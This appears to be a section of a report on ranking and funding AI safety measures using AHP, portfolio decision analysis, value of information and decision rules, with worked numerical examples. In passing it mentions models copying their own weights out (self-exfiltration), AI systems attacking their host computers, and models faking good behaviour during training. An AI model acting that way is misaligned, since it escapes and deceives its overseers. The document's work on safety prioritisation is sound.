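It is unclear whether anyone has used the AHP to rank safety measures for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues' view that multi-criteria methods are largely untested in this area suggests that any such ranking would be unusual, though one may exist. A near case is *Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education*, which applies the AHP to 24 risks that AI poses to universities. After screening about 200 records, the researchers used 29 sources to define six criteria and the risks under each. They then derived weights from pairwise comparisons and checked that the consistency ratio was no higher than 0.10:

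| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Academic integrity | 29% |
| Data protection and compliance | 19% |
| Bias and discrimination | 19% |
| Misinformation | 12% |
| Student disengagement and critical thinking | 12% |
| Transparency and dependency | 8% |

The study ranks risks rather than the measures that address them. A university might give academic integrity the most weight and still find that its best investment is in data protection, if a cheap fix exists there and nobody knows how to stop students cheating. The study's summary also lists academic integrity and data protection as the top priorities but leaves out bias, even though bias has the same 19% weight as data protection. The researchers have released their comparison matrices and weights, so other universities can check the calculation and change the judgements they disagree with.

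### How the ratings age

The experts' ratings date from particular points in AI development. When the 2024 panel answered, the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The research survey closed in March 2025, and by its publication in May, O'Brien and colleagues were already warning of new problems with models that reason at length before answering.

Incidents involving AI agents in 2026 should change some ratings, but how much a ranking changes depends on its formula. In the 2025 survey, research on preventing *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, ranked 58th, with an importance of 4.0 and a tractability of 2.75. If an incident convinced all four raters to raise importance to the maximum of 5, the area would still rank only 40th, because the incident would not make the problem easier to solve and tractability would stay at 2.75 (own calculation).

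One project rated at the 2026 workshop would study how an AI system might attack the computers that host it. Its importance score was 29.13, outside the top ten. The published figures imply that eight experts rated it, with two 5s, three 4s and three 3s. If an incident led two of them to raise their ratings from 4 to 5, the score would rise to 51.6 and the project would overtake the deterrence strategy to rank first (own calculation). Similar news would therefore change which measure ranks first in the workshop's ranking but barely affect the other ranking.

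Some ratings probably go out of date more slowly than others. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections can reveal problems that nobody expected, so their value depends less on which kind of AI system is in use. A training method designed for chatbots could lose much of its value once companies start using agents that work unsupervised for hours. This is a reason to discount old ratings by different amounts, though none of the surveys measured how quickly opinions change.

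A ranking can also go out of date because people follow it. Under the 2026 cost-effectiveness formula, a project that nobody is working on loses half its score when the first team starts. The authors hope people will take up their recommendations, so they should update the counts of existing efforts first.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest running their survey continuously. To measure a change in opinion, the organisers would have to ask the same experts the same questions, because a new set of raters could change the ranking even if nobody had changed their mind. The first-place measure had only three importance ratings, so very few new raters would be needed to change the ranking.

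## From a ranking to a decision

A funder with a stable, up-to-date ranking still has to decide which measures to fund. Funding them in ranked order until the money runs out works if each measure's value is independent of the others, but safety measures often catch the same failures, so one may add less once another is funded.

### Why the top measures may not be the best set

In a hypothetical case, measure X catches 60% of dangerous failures and measure Y catches 55%, but X catches every failure that Y does. Measure Z catches only 30%, but independently of the other two, so it also catches 30% of the failures they miss. Scored one at a time, the measures rank X, Y, Z.

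| Set (invented) | Sum of separate scores | Failures the set catches |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 115 | 60% |
| X and Z | 90 | 72% |
| Y and Z | 85 | 68.5% |
| All three | 145 | 72% |

The two top-ranked measures make the worst pair. Once the funder has X, Y adds nothing, while Z catches 30% of the 40% that X misses, or another 12 percentage points. A ranking of single measures can't show how well measures work together, which is a good reason to also ask experts which combinations they prefer, as Uuk and colleagues did.

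Overlap matters most for the worst harms, because protection against them usually depends on several safeguards not all failing at once. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, this happens 10% of the time, so the last nine safeguards add nothing. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the chance that two such safeguards fail together to 3.7%, from 1% if they were independent.

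Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail under the same five conditions, such as when a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Using all three together therefore gives less protection than one might expect from three techniques.

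The same comparison shows why counting a technique's weaknesses isn't enough. Learning from human ratings has five of the seven weaknesses. So does debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, although its cost might prove to be a sixth. A funder might want to pair one of them with representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Learning from human ratings shares two weaknesses with representation engineering. Debate shares only one, the risk that good behaviour in training won't carry over to new situations, so it makes the better pair on paper. That pair may not work in practice, because Dung and Mai know of nobody who has built debate into a leading general-purpose system. They also call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failure rates.

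### Choosing a set within a budget

*Portfolio decision analysis* compares whole sets of options to find the most valuable set the funder can afford. In *Portfolio Decision Analysis*, a review of 148 articles, Liesiö, Salo and colleagues (2021) point out that 30 projects to accept or reject give about a billion possible sets. A computer therefore has to do the searching.

Suppose X costs $3 million, and Y and Z cost $2 million each. With $5 million, the funder should buy X and Z. With $4 million, the best set is Y and Z, which leaves out the top-ranked measure. The fifth million adds only 3.5 points, and the funder may have a better use for it.

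Some measures also have prerequisites. Third-party auditors can't do much without access to the models, so a rule that guarantees access may have to come first. An expert who scores the access rule alone may reasonably give it a score of zero, because access prevents no harm until someone uses it. The rule would then rank last, even though audits depend on it. In a portfolio model, the analyst can add a constraint that allows audits to be selected only if the access rule is too.

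To handle overlaps, analysts usually add up the separate scores and then correct the total:

value of a set = sum of its measures' scores + sum of corrections for the combinations it contains

The correction for X and Y is −55, since 60 + 55 − 55 = 60. For X and Z it is −18, and for Y and Z it is −16.5. With only these corrections, the full set would score 55.5, less than X alone. That total leaves out the failures that all three measures catch, because it adds them once for each measure and subtracts them once for each pair. A further correction of +16.5 puts them back. A correction can also be positive because two measures reinforce each other.

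### The extra judgements

Liesiö, Salo and colleagues note that analysts can rarely estimate interactions from hard data, so these corrections again depend on expert judgement. A list of 50 measures has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three that could interact.

Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how strong the interactions are. Liesiö, Kee and Malo (2024), in *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, simulated choices among 30 projects with a budget of half their total cost. In a test with strong interactions, ignoring them produced sets worth on average half as much as the best one and changed nearly 40% of the decisions about individual projects. With weak interactions, the losses were much smaller. The study also included a real case with ten research projects, in which the largest interaction was worth less than 5% of an average project.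 The reported loss from ignoring interactions in this case exceeded half the achievable value only in a version with every interaction multiplied by 100.

Nobody has measured how strongly AI safety measures interact, so it's unclear which of these results applies. But in the simulations with only pairwise interactions, accounting for the largest fifth of them recovered most of the achievable value. So a funder could ask experts to name the few strongest overlaps and dependencies, and estimate only those.

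Another shortcut is to build the set one measure at a time, each time adding the one that contributes most to those already chosen. In the invented case, this picks X and then Z. In *Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions*, Durbach, Algorta and colleagues (2020) calculated that choosing ten projects from 50 this way requires experts to assess 445 pairs instead of 1,225. In their simulations, the method achieved about 85% of the available gains once the budget reached 30% of the projects' total cost. Methods that ignored interactions generally did much worse.

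Those simulations included only projects that reinforce each other. For measures that only overlap, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the step-by-step method achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if the funder can buy a fixed number of measures. But the method can fail when measures are prerequisites for each other. If audits are worthless without the access rule and the rule is worthless without audits, neither looks worth adding first, so the funder should treat the two as a single option.

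### When a dispute is worth settling

Before choosing, the funder could pay for research. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, give the standard formula, which in words is

value of information = average result if the funder learns the truth and then chooses − best average result if the funder chooses now

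Suppose the funder can afford only one of two measures, P and Q, and two experts disagree about both:

| Cut in risk, in percentage points (invented) | If expert 1 is right | If expert 2 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Q | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

A funder who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should choose Q now, for an average of 3.5 points. If the funder could first learn who is right, it would choose P when expert 1 is right and get 4 points, or Q when expert 2 is right and get 5. The average is 4.5, so the information is worth 1 point. The funder should not pay more for a study than it would pay for a 1-point cut in risk, unless the study would also help with other decisions.

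If both experts thought Q was better, settling their dispute would not help the funder choose, however far apart their numbers were. For example, if they agreed that P cuts the risk by 1 point but disagreed about whether Q cuts it by 2 or 20, the funder would buy Q either way.

Real studies can be wrong. A study that identified the right expert 80% of the time would be worth only 0.4 points. P becomes the better choice only when the funder is more than two-thirds sure that expert 1 is right, so a study that was right 65% of the time would be worth nothing. Even if it favoured expert 1, the funder should still choose Q.

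Runge and colleagues applied the method to whooping cranes, an endangered bird that conservationists were reintroducing in Wisconsin. The birds kept abandoning their nests, and nobody knew why. Ten experts predicted how well seven strategies would work under each of eight explanations. Restoring meadows to provide more food had the best average score, 0.590 out of 1. Learning the true explanation first would have raised the expected score by about 20%, to 0.707.

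Less plausible explanations were sometimes more useful to test. The experts gave a 23% chance that the birds lacked food at the refuge, but testing this would have had almost no value because the meadow strategy already addressed it. They gave human disturbance only a 10% chance, yet resolving that uncertainty accounted for 32% of the total value, because the best strategy would have been very different if disturbance were the explanation. For one of the four objectives, the number of breeding pairs, information had no value because restoring meadows was best under every explanation.

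The calculation behind these results averaged the experts' best guesses, so it left out how widely they disagreed about each prediction. More generally, Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) point out in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that the value of information depends on the probabilities the analyst starts with. If the funder were 95% sure that expert 2 was right, learning the truth about P and Q would seem to be worth only 0.1 points. An overconfident funder will therefore tend to undervalue the research most likely to correct its views.

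### Which doubts to investigate first

Developers who write safety cases face a similar choice, because they can't investigate every doubt about their argument at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with doubts that challenge the logic of the argument, then those that would require the biggest changes if they proved correct. For the rest, they propose a score:

score = (w(probability) × probability + w(impact) × impact) / (w(effort) × effort)

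Probability is the chance that the doubt will prove correct. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the doubt proved wrong. Effort is a relative estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work needed to find out.

Their example, which uses hypothetical numbers, concerns a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within a week. One doubt is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The other is that managers under pressure may keep the system running:

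| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers delay the shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Barrett and colleagues warn that the weights will strongly affect the outcome, and recommend a sensitivity analysis. In this example the weights change the scores but can't change the order, because the first doubt is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort than the second. The weights could change the order if we added a third, invented doubt with a probability of 0.30, an impact of 0.30 and an effort of 0.6. It scores 1.00 with equal weights, but overtakes the first doubt once impact has slightly more than twice the weight of probability.

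Changing the weight on effort never changes the order, because the weight divides every score by the same number. A team short of staff therefore couldn't use it to move easy tasks up the list. To give effort more influence, the team would have to raise effort to a power greater than one.

The formula also leaves out whether an answer would change the decision. Disproving the first doubt would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%, which wouldn't be enough if the developer required 95%. A value-of-information calculation would rank doubts higher if resolving them could change whether the developer releases the system. But Barrett and colleagues want developers to resolve every doubt eventually, and to use the score only to decide the order. The order still matters because finding a fatal flaw early can save months of work.

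### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Calculating the value of information requires a probability that each expert is right. If the people making the decision can't agree on these probabilities, they can use a rule that doesn't need them. If they treat the experts equally, rank acceptability doesn't favor either P or Q, because each comes first half the time. The rules below also account for how much the funder loses by choosing wrongly.

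*Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. P could cut the risk by as little as 1 point and Q by as little as 2, so maximin favours Q. The main objection is that maximin ignores everything except the worst case. It would still choose Q if P could cut the risk by as much as 100 points, because P could also cut it by only 1. It also gives great influence to whichever expert is most pessimistic about a measure, even if that expert is probably wrong.

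*Minimax regret* selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better the funder could have done. P has a regret of 4 points if expert 2 is right, because Q would have cut the risk by 5 points instead of 1. Q has a regret of at most 2, so this rule also selects Q. But adding an option that the funder doesn't choose can change the answer, as in the rank reversals described earlier. Suppose a new measure, R, cuts the risk by 8 points if expert 1 is right and by nothing if expert 2 is. The largest regrets become 4 for P, 6 for Q and 5 for R. Under this rule, the funder should now switch from Q to P, although neither expert has changed their mind about either measure.

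A third approach is to spread the money. If half the money buys half the benefit, and P and Q don't overlap, the results are:

| Spending (invented) | Expert 1 right | Expert 2 right | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on P | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All on Q | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Half on each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One-third on P, two-thirds on Q | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Splitting the money evenly guarantees at least 3 points, the highest minimum of any division. Putting one-third into P gives the smallest possible regret. If a funder considers the experts equally likely to be right, an even split scores half a point less on average than buying only Q.

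The main objection to spreading the money is that many measures don't work at half size. For example, an audit team too small to examine a model properly may find nothing. If half its budget gave each measure only 30% of its benefit, an even split would cut the risk by 1.8 points whichever expert was right, which is worse than Q's worst case. If half the budget gave 70% of the benefit, the split would cut the risk by 4.2 points, which is better than even Q's average. The funder should therefore find out how each measure's benefit changes with its budget before dividing the money.

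When these rules disagree, the funder can look for a break-even value, as with the weights earlier. For P and Q, that value is two-thirds confidence in expert 1. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is below two-thirds.
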